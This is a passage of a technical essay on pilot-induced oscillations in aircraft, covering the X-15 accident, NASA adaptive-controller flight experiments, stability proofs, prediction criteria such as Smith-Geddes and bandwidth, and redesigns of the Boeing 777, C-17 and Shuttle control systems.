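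The official investigation board focused on what happened after Adams switched to manual control. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, places the decisive events earlier. NASA had not tested the wingtip experiment for flight at high altitude, and the electrical disturbance left Adams without reliable control. Ground controllers could see that their data had gone wrong and heard Adams report warning lights, yet they kept telling him that he was "looking real good". Barshi and colleagues conclude that the controllers could very likely have saved the flight by ending the mission then.

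They still attribute the aircraft's destruction to loads from an oscillation that the MH-96 produced, and think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had switched the system off when he took manual control, as the procedure required. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) similarly emphasize failures of the electrical power, controls and instruments that misled the pilot.

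A more optimistic view is that the MH-96 was simply an early, poor adaptive controller. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight, modeling the electrical fault as one tail surface losing 80 percent of its effectiveness. The simulated aircraft lost control with the MH-96, but it recovered and completed the flight with a modern adaptive controller that has a mathematical guarantee of stability. They concluded that with such a controller, all of the X-15's nearly 200 flights would have ended safely.

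The simulation supports the claim that modern controllers handle a damaged tail better, but not the claim about the real flight. In the real flight, the disturbance lowered the gains and turned off the thrusters, but the simulated aircraft had no thrusters. An automatic loop replaced Adams and steered along the planned path, so the simulation could not reproduce a pilot misreading a display. The better controller might have prevented the final oscillation, but by then the aircraft had already been sideways at Mach 5.

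The MH-96 probably contributed to the accident twice, first by letting electrical noise disable the thrusters and then by oscillating during the dive. Neither problem required the pilot to control the aircraft too tightly. The accident is strong evidence that an adaptive controller can respond to the wrong signal, but weaker evidence about what happens when a pilot and a controller adapt to each other.

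### A rocket controller that reacted to the pilot

Better evidence on that point comes from a 2013 experiment. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive controller for its large rocket, the Space Launch System, borrows ideas from the X-15's. NASA wanted to know whether that controller should stay on if astronauts ever steered the rocket by hand. Hanson, Miller and colleagues tested this in an F/A-18 fighter whose computers made it respond in pitch like the rocket (*Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*).

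The adaptive part of the controller was a single gain that multiplied the output of an ordinary fixed controller. The gain could range from half to twice the designed strength. Large tracking errors raised it, on the assumption that the rocket was responding too weakly. Rapid oscillations lowered it, on the assumption that the controller was shaking the structure or the fuel. A third term slowly pulled the gain back to 1.

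Two NASA research pilots flew 25 trajectories, 13 by one and 12 by the other, in six scenarios with the adaptation on or off. On each run, the aircraft started with its nose about 35 degrees above the horizon, and the pilot tried to lower it at a steady 0.75 degrees per second for about 70 seconds, using a needle that showed the error.

The gain should have stayed near 1 with a healthy simulated rocket, and under the autopilot it did. But when the pilots steered with any vigor, the controller treated their fast stick movements as structural vibration and lowered the gain. The rocket then responded less, and the pilots made larger corrections, which lowered the gain further. In three of the four comparisons, PIO ratings were equal or worse with adaptation, and measured workload was higher.

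The conflict was clearer in a failure scenario, in which wind shear hit the simulated rocket and two engines jammed at full deflection, so the controller needed to raise its gain. One pilot corrected aggressively, and the gain swung between its limits of 0.5 and 2. The pilot reported a growing oscillation and gave a PIO rating of 5. The same pilot immediately tried again with the adaptation still on, but avoided tight control. The gain no longer swung between its limits, and tracking was about as good as without adaptation, although the pilot still gave a rating of 4.

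These two runs are the most persuasive evidence in the experiment because the pilot, the failure and the adaptive law were the same and only the pilot's technique changed. The controller's assumptions held only when the pilot flew gently.

Adaptation helped in other scenarios. When one pilot's steering made the simulated fuel slosh, the rocket exceeded its load limit after about 48 seconds with adaptation off. With it on, the pilot completed the run with much less effort. In another scenario, where the rocket's basic motion was unstable, one pilot got into a full PIO without adaptation, holding the stick at one extreme and reversing it about every 8 seconds. The same pilot gave a better PIO rating with adaptation on.

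Miller (2014), in *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)*, explains these mixed results. The pilot and the controller complemented each other when the problem called for less gain, because the structure's shaking and the pilot's rapid movements both lowered it. They conflicted when the problem called for more gain, because the controller reduced its response as the pilot worked harder.

The experiment had two pilots and few repetitions, so it cannot show how often this would happen. The pilots were also still learning. One rated the healthy rocket, with adaptation off, 5 at the start of the flight and 3 at the end, after deciding to treat the task as "almost open-loop". The manual steering design was a prototype and had a PIO tendency even without adaptation. Still, the gain recordings show the mechanism directly, so the finding does not depend on the ratings alone. Hanson and colleagues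 advised against combining the two systems without changing the design. A crew would probably steer by hand only after a failure, when people naturally tighten their control.

### Controllers that compare the aircraft with a model

The rocket controller adjusted one number. A more ambitious approach, model reference adaptive control, tries to restore a particular way of flying. It works as follows:

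1. Designers write a reference model, a short set of equations for how the aircraft ought to respond to the stick.
2. During the flight, a computer feeds the pilot's stick movements into the model and calculates the response that a healthy aircraft would have.
3. The computer subtracts this from the aircraft's measured response, which gives the tracking error.
4. An update law uses the error to change the controller's adjustable parameters.
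5. The new parameters change the commands to the control surfaces, and the cycle begins again.

The controller can compensate for a failure without identifying it. If a jammed surface makes the aircraft roll too slowly, the controller adjusts its parameters based on that error alone until the remaining surfaces make up the difference.

NASA's NF-15B used a version of this idea in which a small neural network supplied the corrections. The network was a weighted sum of products of measured quantities, and the computer updated the weights 80 times a second. To keep the weights from changing with every small error, the designers added dead zones, ranges of error that had no effect on the updates. They set the zones at 120 percent of the errors they had seen in simulations of moderately vigorous maneuvers.

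Two test pilots flew in close formation with one tail surface frozen at 0, 2 or 4 degrees from its normal position. The table gives their ratings for fine tracking, with handling first and PIO second. On the healthy aircraft, both pilots rated the handling 2, and their PIO ratings were 1 and 2.

| Frozen position | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A | 5 and 4, later 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 to 4 |
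| Normal | B | 4 and 4 | Pitch: 4 and 2; roll: **7 and 4** |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 and 2 | Pitch: 4 and 2; roll: **7 and 5** |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| 4 degrees away | B | 3 and 2 | Pitch: 4 and 2; roll: 4 and 2 |

Adaptation improved the pitch response. In one of pilot A's flights, it made the aircraft respond faster and cut unwanted roll by about 30 percent. But pilot B had roll PIOs in two of three flights with adaptation, while pilot A had none.

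Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem by putting the final weights from each flight into a linear model of the aircraft. One weight, which fed roll motion into the pitch control, had grown large in pilot B's two bad flights. It reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, as intended, but also distorted the roll response. In the model, changing another weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50 restored a normal roll response.

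That weight had hardly moved during the flight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the PIO. An oscillation bad enough for the pilot to rate the aircraft 7 was too small to cause any adaptation. A narrower dead zone would have let the network respond, but would also have made it more sensitive to noise and ordinary maneuvering.

The pilots' own learning may have contributed to the PIO. Their diagonal stick movements linked roll and pitch, which could have influenced how the weights changed. In the two PIO flights, sideways stick movements also caused pitching in the opposite direction from the other flights, so a pilot who had learned to compensate for the old coupling might have been compensating the wrong way. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes did not know whether this reversal contributed, and two flights are too few to tell.

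### The F/A-18 flights of 2011

NASA next tried simpler adaptive controllers, partly because systems with fewer changing parameters are easier to verify. It tested them on ten flights in 2011, using the same F/A-18 that later imitated the rocket. According to Miller, the controllers improved handling about as much as the NF-15B's network had, but the flights also revealed several kinds of adverse interaction between pilot and controller, for which the team identified design fixes.

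In *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues report on three of these controllers. Pilots flew 112 feet behind another aircraft, lined up a mark on their display with its wingtip and held it there for at least 10 to 15 seconds. In one simulated failure, moving the stick sideways also pitched the nose. The researchers chose this failure because it was unpleasant to fly. An earlier Air Force study had found that pitching caused by roll harms handling three times as much as rolling caused by pitch.

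The most complex controller, which had a parameter specifically for such disturbances, practically removed the effects of the failure. All three pilots gave it the same fine-tracking ratings as the healthy aircraft. The two simpler controllers had only one effective parameter for pitch, which governed how strongly the aircraft resisted pitching. Rolling pushed this parameter away from its normal value and deliberate pitching pushed it back, so the aircraft's pitch damping depended on what the pilot had just been doing.

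With a tail surface frozen, one of the simpler controllers caused a different problem. Its designers had made it learn more slowly when the pilot's inputs were large, to keep vigorous maneuvers from causing too much adaptation. But the learning suddenly sped up as the stick passed near its center. In one pilot's flight, the pitch parameter swung back and forth by more than 1 without settling. The pilot had to work harder in pitch and rated the handling 4, compared with 3 for the simplest controller.

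A one-point difference from one pilot is weak evidence of harm, and no pilot reported a PIO in these tests. The recordings are more useful than the rating because they show how the pilot's stick movements changed the controller's behavior. They also show that better tracking of the reference model does not always mean better handling. The most complex controller greatly reduced that pilot's tracking errors with the frozen surface, but still received a rating of 4.

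### How fast should the controller adapt?

*Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior*, by Trujillo, Gregory and colleagues, explains these surprises by noting that an aircraft with an adaptive controller has two of them, the software and the pilot. Each treats the other's changes as changes in the aircraft. The pilot cannot easily tell whether a better response came from moving the stick differently or from new parameters in the computer, and the computer cannot separate the pilot's learning from the failure it is correcting.

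Trujillo and colleagues tested how pilots flew through control surface failures when the controller took different lengths of time to adapt. When it took longer, pitch and roll errors were larger and pilots moved the stick more. Deviations from the intended height and course also grew during the failure, then slowly returned to their earlier levels. Pilots could change their behavior while the controller was still changing its own, so Trujillo and colleagues recommend that the controller adapt as fast as possible.

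The recommendation makes sense, because a controller that adapts quickly gives the pilot less time to learn habits that will soon be wrong. But the experiment does not rule out another explanation for the errors. A slow controller also leaves the pilot flying a damaged aircraft for longer, which would increase errors even if the pilot did not adapt at all.

Adaptation can also be too fast. The F/A-18 controller whose learning sped up near the center of the stick became less predictable, and the rocket's gain moved quickly enough to swing between its extremes within a single run. Fast adaptation helps if the parameters settle before the pilot adjusts, but if the pilot's corrections keep moving them, it only makes the aircraft's behavior change more quickly.

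### What a stability proof covers

Modern adaptive controllers often come with a proof of stability, which the MH-96 lacked. A simplified example of roll control shows what such a proof establishes. Suppose the aircraft's roll rate *p* obeys

dp/dt = −a·p + b·(u + θ·p)

where *u* is the command to the control surfaces, *a* and *b* are known positive numbers, and θ is an unknown effect of damage. The reference model is the same aircraft without damage, driven by the pilot's command *r*:

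dp_m/dt = −a·p_m + b·r

If the controller knew θ, it could cancel the damage by setting *u* = *r* − θ·*p*. Since it does not, it uses an estimate, θ̂, and updates that estimate from the tracking error *e* = *p* − *p_m*, with a learning rate γ:

dθ̂/dt = γ·e·p

Now combine the tracking error and the error in the estimate into one quantity:

V = e² + (b/γ)·(θ − θ̂)²

Working out how *V* changes, the terms containing the unknown θ cancel, leaving

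dV/dt = −2a·e²

The right-hand side is never positive, so *V* never increases. Both errors therefore stay within a limit fixed at the start, however bad the initial estimate is. If the command *r* is bounded, the tracking error shrinks to zero. By the formula for *V*, faster learning (a larger γ) also lowers the limit on the tracking error.

However, the estimate may not converge on the true θ. If the pilot's inputs do not exercise the aircraft in enough different ways, several sets of parameters may produce the same small error, yet they can lead to very different behavior when the pilot later does something new.

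Real designs are more elaborate, but they rest on similar assumptions:

- The adjustable parameters can cancel the damage. Engineers call this the matching condition, and it fails if the remaining surfaces cannot produce the needed forces.
- The unknown effects are constant or change slowly compared with the aircraft's motion.
- The controller measures the relevant motions accurately and promptly.
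- The control surfaces do what the computer commands, or their limits are known and built into the proof.

The guaranteed controller that Dydek and colleagues designed for the X-15 accounts for limits on how far the control surfaces can move, as does the version in their later *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). A limit on how fast they can move is different, and the X-15-3's tail surfaces were moving as fast as they could when the aircraft broke up.

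A deeper difficulty is that the proof treats *r* as an external signal, but a pilot chooses each command by watching the aircraft. The calculation of dV/dt is correct for any command, so the proof can hold throughout a PIO. The aircraft follows its reference model almost perfectly while the pilot drives that model into wider and wider swings.

Even if the controller adapts perfectly and the aircraft responds as intended, the pilot's own limits remain. If that aircraft behaves like an integrator, the loop in the crossover model is still stable only when ω_c·τ is less than π/2, where ω_c reflects how tightly the pilot controls and τ is the pilot's delay. A stability proof that includes the pilot therefore has to limit one or the other. Habboush and Yildiz (2022) modeled both the pilot and the controller as adapting and showed that the motions stay bounded if the pilot's delay does not exceed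 a certain limit.

Including the pilot's adaptation improves on treating *r* as an outside signal. But any such proof needs a rule for how the pilot adapts, and the pilots in NASA's flights did not consistently follow one. The pilot in the rocket experiment abandoned tight control between one run and the next, in effect becoming a different controller.

"Bounded" is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. It means that the motion never exceeds some finite size, which may be larger than the aircraft can survive. The rocket's adaptive gain always stayed between 0.5 and 2, as its designers intended, even on the run that the pilot rated 5 for a growing oscillation.

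## Can these oscillations be predicted before they happen?

Engineers can predict the simplest pilot-induced oscillations fairly well. If an aircraft responds in proportion to the stick but with too much lag, they can usually identify the danger by measuring its response before a pilot encounters it. Prediction is much less reliable when a control surface is moving as fast as it can or the aircraft's response changes partway through a flight, and those cases include most severe oscillations. To find them, engineers still depend largely on test pilots, who may fly an aircraft many times without provoking one.

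### Bandwidth and phase delay

One popular criterion uses only the aircraft's response to the stick. A pilot or a computer moves the stick back and forth at increasing frequencies while instruments record how far the pitch attitude lags behind the stick. Engineers calculate two numbers from the recording.

Bandwidth, ω_BW, is the frequency at which the attitude trails the stick by 135 degrees, as the National Research Council defines it. A pilot correcting errors in simple proportion at this frequency still has 45 degrees of phase margin. Phase delay, τ_p, measures how quickly lag builds up past the half-cycle point. If ω_180 is the frequency at which the lag reaches 180 degrees, then:

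τ_p = (lag at 2ω_180 − 180) / (57.3 · 2ω_180)

When lag builds up steeply, even a small increase in pilot gain can take the loop from steady to oscillating.

Take an aircraft whose stick sets the pitch rate, with an effective delay of 0.2 seconds. Its attitude trails the stick by 90 + 57.3·ω·0.2 degrees. The lag reaches 135 degrees at 3.9 rad/s, which is the bandwidth, and 180 degrees at 7.85 rad/s. At twice that frequency, 15.7 rad/s, the lag is 270 degrees, so:

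τ_p = (270 − 180) / (57.3 · 15.7) = 0.10 seconds

The National Research Council committee considered an aircraft safe for landing if its bandwidth was between 1 and 6 rad/s and its phase delay was no more than 0.15 seconds. This aircraft passes, but with a delay of 0.4 seconds it would fail because its phase delay would double to 0.20 seconds. Its bandwidth would halve to 2 rad/s, which is still within the range. The high-lag aircraft in the committee's earlier comparison also fails, with a phase delay of 0.19 seconds.

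### Criteria that include a pilot

The Neal-Smith criterion adds a mathematical model of the pilot. The engineer adjusts this model until the pilot and aircraft together follow a target accurately up to a chosen frequency. The engineer then calculates how much lead the pilot has to supply and how much the loop amplifies motion at its worst frequency. Both increase with delay. At 3.5 rad/s, every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 20 degrees of lag, which the pilot must offset with more lead.

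Neal and Smith's original boundaries sorted aircraft by general handling. Researchers at the Moscow Aviation Institute later measured pilots in a simulator and drew separate boundaries for PIO.

The Smith-Geddes criterion is quicker to apply. It uses a formula from laboratory experiments of about 1965 to estimate the frequency at which a pilot would control the aircraft. It predicts a PIO if the aircraft's attitude trails the stick by 180 degrees or more at that frequency, which is about 4.6 rad/s for an aircraft whose stick sets the pitch rate.

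The committee applied these methods to the same simple aircraft to find how much effective delay would make it prone to PIO:

| Criterion | Delay at the boundary |
|---|---|
| Neal-Smith, with the Moscow boundaries | 0.29 s |
| Bandwidth and phase delay, for landing | 0.30 s |
| Smith-Geddes | 0.34 s |
| Bandwidth and phase delay, for precise maneuvering | 0.38 s |
| Phase delay, with a boundary drawn by Gibson | 0.40 s |

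The results are close enough to be useful for design. But this aircraft's only flaw is its delay, and every method in the table is sensitive to delay, so the results are not five independent confirmations.

### A criterion for rate limiting

None of these methods accounts for a control surface that cannot keep up. The open-loop onset point, a criterion developed in Germany, does so in four steps:

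1. Assume how the pilot controls the aircraft and how large the commands become.
2. Find the frequency at which the surface starts to fall behind.
3. Calculate the gain and lag around the whole loop at that frequency.
4. Check whether this point falls inside a region that engineers have drawn around known cases of PIO with rate limiting.

Suppose a surface can move at 40 degrees per second, the total delay is 0.3 seconds, and the pilot is controlling at 3.5 rad/s. If the surface has to swing 15 degrees to each side, it starts to fall behind at 2.7 rad/s. At that frequency, the loop makes a swing 1.3 times as large and the lag is only 44 degrees short of 180, so extra lag is dangerous. If the surface has to swing only 5 degrees to each side, it starts to fall behind at 8 rad/s. There the loop reduces a swing to less than half its size, so extra lag matters much less.

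In 1997, the committee called the approach fundamentally sound, but nobody had yet used simulations to test its assumptions about the pilot. Engineers have since come to rely on it for airplanes, alongside bandwidth, phase delay and pilots' opinions.

### How often the criteria are right

The criteria predict oscillations well on the flights that engineers used to develop them. In a flight research program called Have PIO, the Smith-Geddes criterion separated six aircraft configurations that had severe oscillations from three that had none. Criteria based on bandwidth and phase delay also separated them well, but engineers had set the boundaries for those criteria partly from the same flights.

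The results were worse in a larger comparison, where the Smith-Geddes criterion predicted PIO in 48 of 51 cases but only 17 had it. At least 31 of the 48 predictions were therefore false. The criterion classified at most 20 cases correctly, barely more than the 17 it would have got right by predicting PIO every time.

The criterion also missed well-known oscillations in the X-15, the T-38, the YF-12 and the B-2 during refueling, though it correctly identified those in the Shuttle and the F-8. Rate limiting or a sudden change in the aircraft played a large part in at least the first three misses. Bandwidth and phase delay also put the X-15 and YF-12 well inside the safe region. They predict the T-38's oscillation only if engineers add a separate limit on how far the nose drops back after the pilot releases the stick.

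The result can also depend on how engineers define the pilot's input. When Boeing measured the 777's roll response from the position of the control wheel, the phase delay was always below 0.14 seconds, within the usual roll limit of 0.17. When measured from the force on the wheel, the delay was 0.2 to 0.34 seconds, over the limit. Pilots found no PIO tendency in demanding simulated refueling, so wheel position was the better choice for this aircraft.

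Criteria have also failed to predict oscillations in helicopters. The National Research Council describes a test in which pilots had to hover beside a moving vehicle. Adding 0.1 seconds of delay raised the phase delay from 0.10 to 0.17 seconds and caused a clear PIO, yet the handling still counted as adequate under the military helicopter standard. The helicopter's motion may have been shaking the pilot's arm and therefore the stick, an effect that no criterion included.

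A criterion can be most useful when it rules out a proposed fix. *Pilot-Induced Oscillation Research* (Shafer and Steinmetz, 2001) includes a Boeing engineer's account of the T-45, a Navy trainer that tended to weave from side to side after landing. Boeing took a PIO criterion meant for pitch, adapted it to ground steering, and predicted that faster nosewheel steering would not cure the problem. Flight tests confirmed this. Boeing then reduced the lag with stronger automatic damping, but pilots' PIO ratings improved only slightly. The damping worked only for small pedal movements, and pilots also had trouble with the brakes, the feel of the pedals and the way the aircraft leaned.

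The committee concluded that an aircraft has minimal risk of a Category I event if it passes the bandwidth, Smith-Geddes and Gibson criteria together. This assumes that designers have chosen the stick's sensitivity well. However, *A theoretical basis for adverse aircraft-pilot coupling* states that, for the wider problem, no reliable quantitative method can definitively predict how likely these events are.

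### The Boeing 777's thirty-fifth landing

On 24 July 1994, a 777 touched down for the thirty-fifth time in its flight test program. Its speedbrakes, panels on the wing that reduce lift after landing, deployed automatically and more strongly than expected. The aircraft dropped and its nose pitched down. The pilot quickly pulled back on the column, the nose rose too far, and the pilot pushed forward. This happened twice more before the other pilot's intervention and the nose wheel's impact with the runway together ended the oscillation. A similar oscillation occurred later that day, after the crew deployed the speedbrakes by hand.

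According to the National Research Council, the oscillation had a frequency of 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds. The elevators moved at their top speed, as far as 25 degrees one way and 30 the other. The aircraft's attitude lagged behind them by about 1.4 seconds, or 200 degrees of phase.

The speedbrakes triggered the oscillation, but the underlying flaw was in the pitch control software. In normal mode, an integrator kept adjusting the elevators while the aircraft's response differed from the pilot's command. After the main wheels touched down, the software kept using its in-flight rules until the nose dropped below a set angle. During those seconds, the integrator made the elevators respond too strongly to slow column movements and added a large lag.

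Boeing retimed the speedbrakes and removed a delay that occurred when the pilot reversed a large column movement. To check whether the aircraft was still prone to PIO, Boeing had a pilot try to hold exact nose angles while rolling along the runway. The test exposed the small oscillation that disappeared in the simpler control mode. Boeing then cut the integrator's gain from 8 to 3 at touchdown. In the next test, the pilot could settle the nose at 7.5, 6 and then 5 degrees. Boeing later added a filter to the column command, and the pilot still had good control.

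In the original software, attitude trailed the column by 180 degrees at almost the same frequency as the oscillation in the runway test. Engineers could have measured this flaw before the first flight if they had examined this brief phase of landing closely enough.

The ground simulator had the same flaw, but Boeing had assumed that a stationary simulator could not test this part of the landing realistically. When pilots later tried the runway task in the simulator, they had to work harder and performed worse, but did not experience it as a PIO. An engineer looking only for oscillations could have missed these signs of the flaw.

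The first five test pilots had all landed the aircraft without difficulty, but five is too few to provide much reassurance. If one pilot in five would trigger a flaw, a random group of five would still miss it about a third of the time.

### Why ordinary testing misses them

Most flying does not require the pilot to correct small errors quickly. A test program can therefore cover every speed, altitude and maneuver an aircraft will normally use without pushing the pilot and aircraft close to their stability limit. As on the F-8, test pilots can also hide an aircraft's faults by adapting to them, often without noticing.

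Simulators let pilots try dangerous conditions safely, but the National Research Council committee says they can fail to reveal a PIO. A ground simulator cannot fully reproduce the accelerations that pilots feel, its display may be poor or delayed, and a pilot who cannot crash feels little urgency. Even with the YF-22's flight recordings, investigators could not recreate its oscillation in a simulator.

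Approaching the dangerous condition in small steps does not help either if the onset is sudden, as it was in the F-14 refueling test.

The committee found that simulations and analysis had revealed a sensitivity to PIO in many programs, but engineers had stopped investigating too soon. It rejected "A pilot would never do that" as a reason not to test a series of commands.

Criteria can also disagree with pilots' opinions when the control system is unconventional. Test pilots liked the YF-22's handling, although some measurements of its control system did not meet the standard criteria. Analyses after the crash suggested that the aircraft might have been prone to PIO, but rate limiting had distorted the recordings too much for engineers to trust the result. The designers of the production F-22 chose a more conventional system, partly so that the criteria would match pilots' opinions better.

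### Tests that look for trouble

To expose a PIO, a test has to make the pilot control tightly. One method, handling qualities during tracking, requires the pilot to chase even very small errors aggressively. The National Research Council committee's suggested tasks include:

- flying along a runway at a constant height of about 5 feet;
- staying within 2 feet of a position in close formation;
- refueling without letting the probe touch the webbing of the basket;
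- changing the landing spot at the last moment;
- disconnecting the autopilot in severe turbulence.

Some pilots and managers object that nobody flies in service the way these tests require. They are partly right. Under the crossover model, any aircraft will oscillate if the pilot's gain is high enough, so an oscillation in an extreme test does not by itself prove that the design is bad. Judging the design also requires knowing how tightly the pilot had to control the aircraft and whether a sound aircraft could do the same task without trouble. But more realistic tasks may leave out the rare moment when a pilot needs such precise control.

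The choice of pilots also matters. Airbus tries to include people new to the aircraft, test pilots who seldom get into PIOs, and pilots who know the problem well. On the 777, customers' pilots were sometimes the first to encounter a type of PIO, and Boeing's own pilots could usually reproduce it once they knew about it.

Klyde reports that two pilots performed the same roll-tracking task in the same aircraft configuration, but only one had a PIO. The pilot without a PIO kept making most stick movements at about 2 rad/s. The other gradually moved up to about 4 rad/s, with a peak in stick activity roughly ten times as strong, and oscillated for much of the run. That pilot rated the handling 6 but did not recognize the PIO, so engineers who relied only on pilots' reports would have missed it.

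Saab used a scripted test to reduce this dependence on the individual pilot. In the "klonk" method, the pilot pulls the stick all the way back and holds it, then pushes it all the way forward until the nose reaches its highest point. The pilot then pulls back until the nose reaches its lowest point, and repeats the cycle perhaps ten times. Full roll commands accompany each movement and slowly fade. The test exposed the kind of growing delay that destroyed the JAS 39 in Stockholm.

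Such testing can be expensive and dangerous. Aircraft that imitate other aircraft in flight avoid many of ground simulators' weaknesses, but the committee describes them as very expensive. Testing with many pilots takes longer, and managers rarely welcome a pilot who is free to hunt for problems. Some failures are too dangerous to try in the air, so a ground simulator with real flight hardware is still the best available way to test them.

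### Detecting an oscillation as it starts

If testing misses a PIO, a computer might still detect it in flight. Klyde looks for the features that define a PIO: an oscillation that is large enough to matter, out of phase with the pilot's input, and at a frequency of about 1 to 8 rad/s. Any one of these features can occur in normal flying.

Several detectors use this pattern. Mitchell presented one, the real-time oscillation verifier, at a NASA workshop in 1999. It estimates the frequency, phase and size of the movements. Klyde's later method continuously finds the frequency at which the pilot is moving the stick most strongly, then looks up the aircraft's lag at that frequency. It raises an alarm when both the lag and the strength of the stick movements exceed set limits.

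Klyde tested the method on 26 recorded runs in a Learjet that could imitate other aircraft. Its predictions matched the pilots' ratings in 23. It missed one PIO out of 10 or 11, depending on how one counts a borderline rating, and raised two false alarms in the other 15 or 16 runs.

Klyde argues that even these errors support the method. A safety system ended the missed run early, and the recordings from both false alarms show several cycles of oscillation. These explanations are plausible, particularly since another pilot had failed to notice a sustained PIO. But Klyde had set the alarm limits after looking at all 26 runs, so the success rate doesn't show how well they would work on new runs. Even a much lower rate of false alarms could be a nuisance on an airliner that makes several landings a day.

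Detection also takes time. In the comparison of two pilots, one began moving the stick faster about 20 seconds into the run, but the measurements did not enter the danger region until about 38 seconds. A detector that needed one full cycle to recognize an oscillation could have warned the 777's crew after 2.5 seconds, with two swings still to come. The same detector would have warned the T-38's pilot only after the aircraft had reached ±5 g.

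Klyde's method is also limited in Category III events because it uses a stored measurement of the aircraft's lag. If a failure or mode change alters the aircraft, that measurement may be wrong just when the pilot is most likely to need a warning.

### What the rules required

In 1997, neither military nor civil rules required manufacturers to test specifically for aircraft-pilot coupling, according to the National Research Council. The US military's flying qualities standard originally prohibited PIOs, with 16 related numerical requirements scattered among many others. An update brought these requirements together, added the Smith-Geddes criterion, and described tight-tracking tasks for flight tests. The updated standard still did not cover Category II and III events well.

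The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American civil aircraft, had no equivalent requirements for any category of PIO. Manufacturers generally decided for themselves how to look for PIO. The agency and the military were both developing more comprehensive specifications at the time.

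## What has stopped the oscillations, and at what cost?

In the crossover model, the pilot and aircraft are stable together only while ω_c·τ stays below π/2, so the two ways to stop a pilot-induced oscillation are to lower the gain and to shorten the delay. Pilots and engineers have done both, at almost every point in the loop. Lower gain leaves the pilot with less control in an emergency, and the delay often comes from parts the aircraft needs for other reasons.

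### Letting go

A pilot who lets go of the stick breaks the loop, and the oscillation then dies away if the aircraft is stable by itself. Making smaller corrections can also work. In the crossover model, a pilot exactly at the stability limit who halves every correction regains a phase margin of 45 degrees. If the control surfaces are rate limited, smaller corrections also reduce the lag. The drawback is less accurate control.

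Craun, Acosta and colleagues write in *Motion-Based Piloted Simulation Evaluation of a Control Allocation Technique* that pilots usually learn to go "hands off", although Malmquist reported that airlines did not teach recovery at all. Going hands off suits a pilot who is chasing a single target, such as a refueling basket, and can give it up. It is much less attractive to a pilot trying to stay between two limits, as in Gray's model. Near the runway, the limits are the ground and a stall, and continuing to oscillate can seem better than hitting the ground or stalling.

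A C-17 military transport developed a roll oscillation on 22 June 1993, during a test of landing with one hydraulic system out of action. According to the National Research Council, the pilot was using the rudder to correct for a crosswind when the wings began to rock. The pilot moved the stick sideways to stop the rocking, and the aircraft began to oscillate at 0.5 Hz. About 15 feet above the ground, with the right wing 10 degrees low, the copilot began making inputs opposite to the pilot's. After two more cycles the aircraft steadied, and the crew abandoned the landing.

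An aircraft on a normal approach sinks at roughly 12 feet per second, so it descends 15 feet in little more than a second. One swing of the C-17 took two seconds. Even if letting go would have ended the oscillation, the aircraft could have reached the ground with a wing still low.

### Taking lag and gain out of the aircraft

The C-17's ailerons, the roll control surfaces on the wings, could move no faster than 37 degrees per second. At 0.5 Hz, they could fully follow a swing of about 12 degrees to each side, but the commands reached 26 degrees one way and 39 the other. By the formula for an ideal rate limiter, a steady swing of that size would add about 55 degrees of phase lag.

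The engineers concluded that the control system had demanded too much of the ailerons, because the gains were high for both the pilot's commands and the automatic stabilization. They reduced the overall roll gain, so that the same stick movement moved the ailerons less. They also removed unnecessary filters and retuned the rest to reduce lag. Finally, they reserved the spoilers, panels on top of the wing, for the pilot's commands, while the ailerons continued to respond to both the pilot and the automatic system.

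For several years nobody reported another such oscillation. Then, after the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, C-17 crews had several on final approach and landing, some of them at night in a war zone. Shweyk and Weltz report in *Design and Validation of Flight Control Law Changes* that some of these aircraft scraped a wing or landed hard. Most were heavily loaded, which made them slower to start and stop rolling. The oscillations began when the pilot moved the stick beyond a certain point. The ailerons reached their top speed and then the end of their travel, and after several cycles the spoilers did too. Because raised spoilers reduce lift, the aircraft also sank faster.

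The first correction had evidently made the problem rarer without removing it. What remained went unnoticed through years of flying, probably because few landings in that time required such tight control of so heavy an aircraft.

Boeing's second redesign cut the roll gain again, especially for large stick movements. It also made the stick's command curve more linear, strengthened the automatic roll damping, and removed another filter and the software limits on how fast the control surfaces could move. As a result, full stick no longer commanded all of the aircraft's roll power in normal flight. The designers reduced the gain only as far as they could while still meeting the standard for how quickly an aircraft must bank.

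A crew might still need full roll power after a failure, so Boeing added an adaptive function that restores it when the aircraft rolls too slowly. The designers restricted this function heavily:

- It can never raise the gain above its value in the old design.
- It has a large dead zone, so nothing changes in normal flight, including landings in the strongest permitted crosswind.
- It raises the gain only when the stick is far from center, and stops doing so if the pilot sharply reverses the stick.
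- It lowers the gain again at fixed rates, whatever the size of the error.

The restriction on stick reversals matters most, because it keeps a pilot who is already oscillating from raising the gain. The adaptive rocket controller that NASA tested in an F/A-18 had no such protection. Boeing checked the redesign by calculation and with pilots in a training simulator, and the results agreed. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ground simulators have often failed to reproduce these oscillations.

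Removing filters has risks because some of them prevent oscillations. The National Research Council's *Precluding Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Events* (1997) explains that engineers filtered the pilot's commands on the CH-53E helicopter and the Boeing 777 to stop oscillations at about 3 Hz in which the structure bent. Those filters also delay the aircraft's response, which reduces the margin against slower oscillations.

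### The Shuttle's suppression filter

After the oscillation on *Enterprise*, NASA looked for a way to lower the stick's gain only when an oscillation seemed likely. Its suppression filter measured how the pilot was moving the stick and adjusted the gain accordingly, because an ordinary filter that weakened fast stick movements would have added lag.

Bailey and Smith (1981), in *An In-Flight Investigation of Pilot-Induced Oscillation Suppression Filters*, describe the logic of the main version that the research company Calspan tested:

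1. The computer reads the stick's position and ignores movements within 0.1 inch of center.
2. It calculates a smoothed measure of how far the stick is moving and another of how fast.
3. It divides the speed by the distance. A swing of size *A* at frequency ω has a speed proportional to *A*·ω, so the ratio estimates ω.
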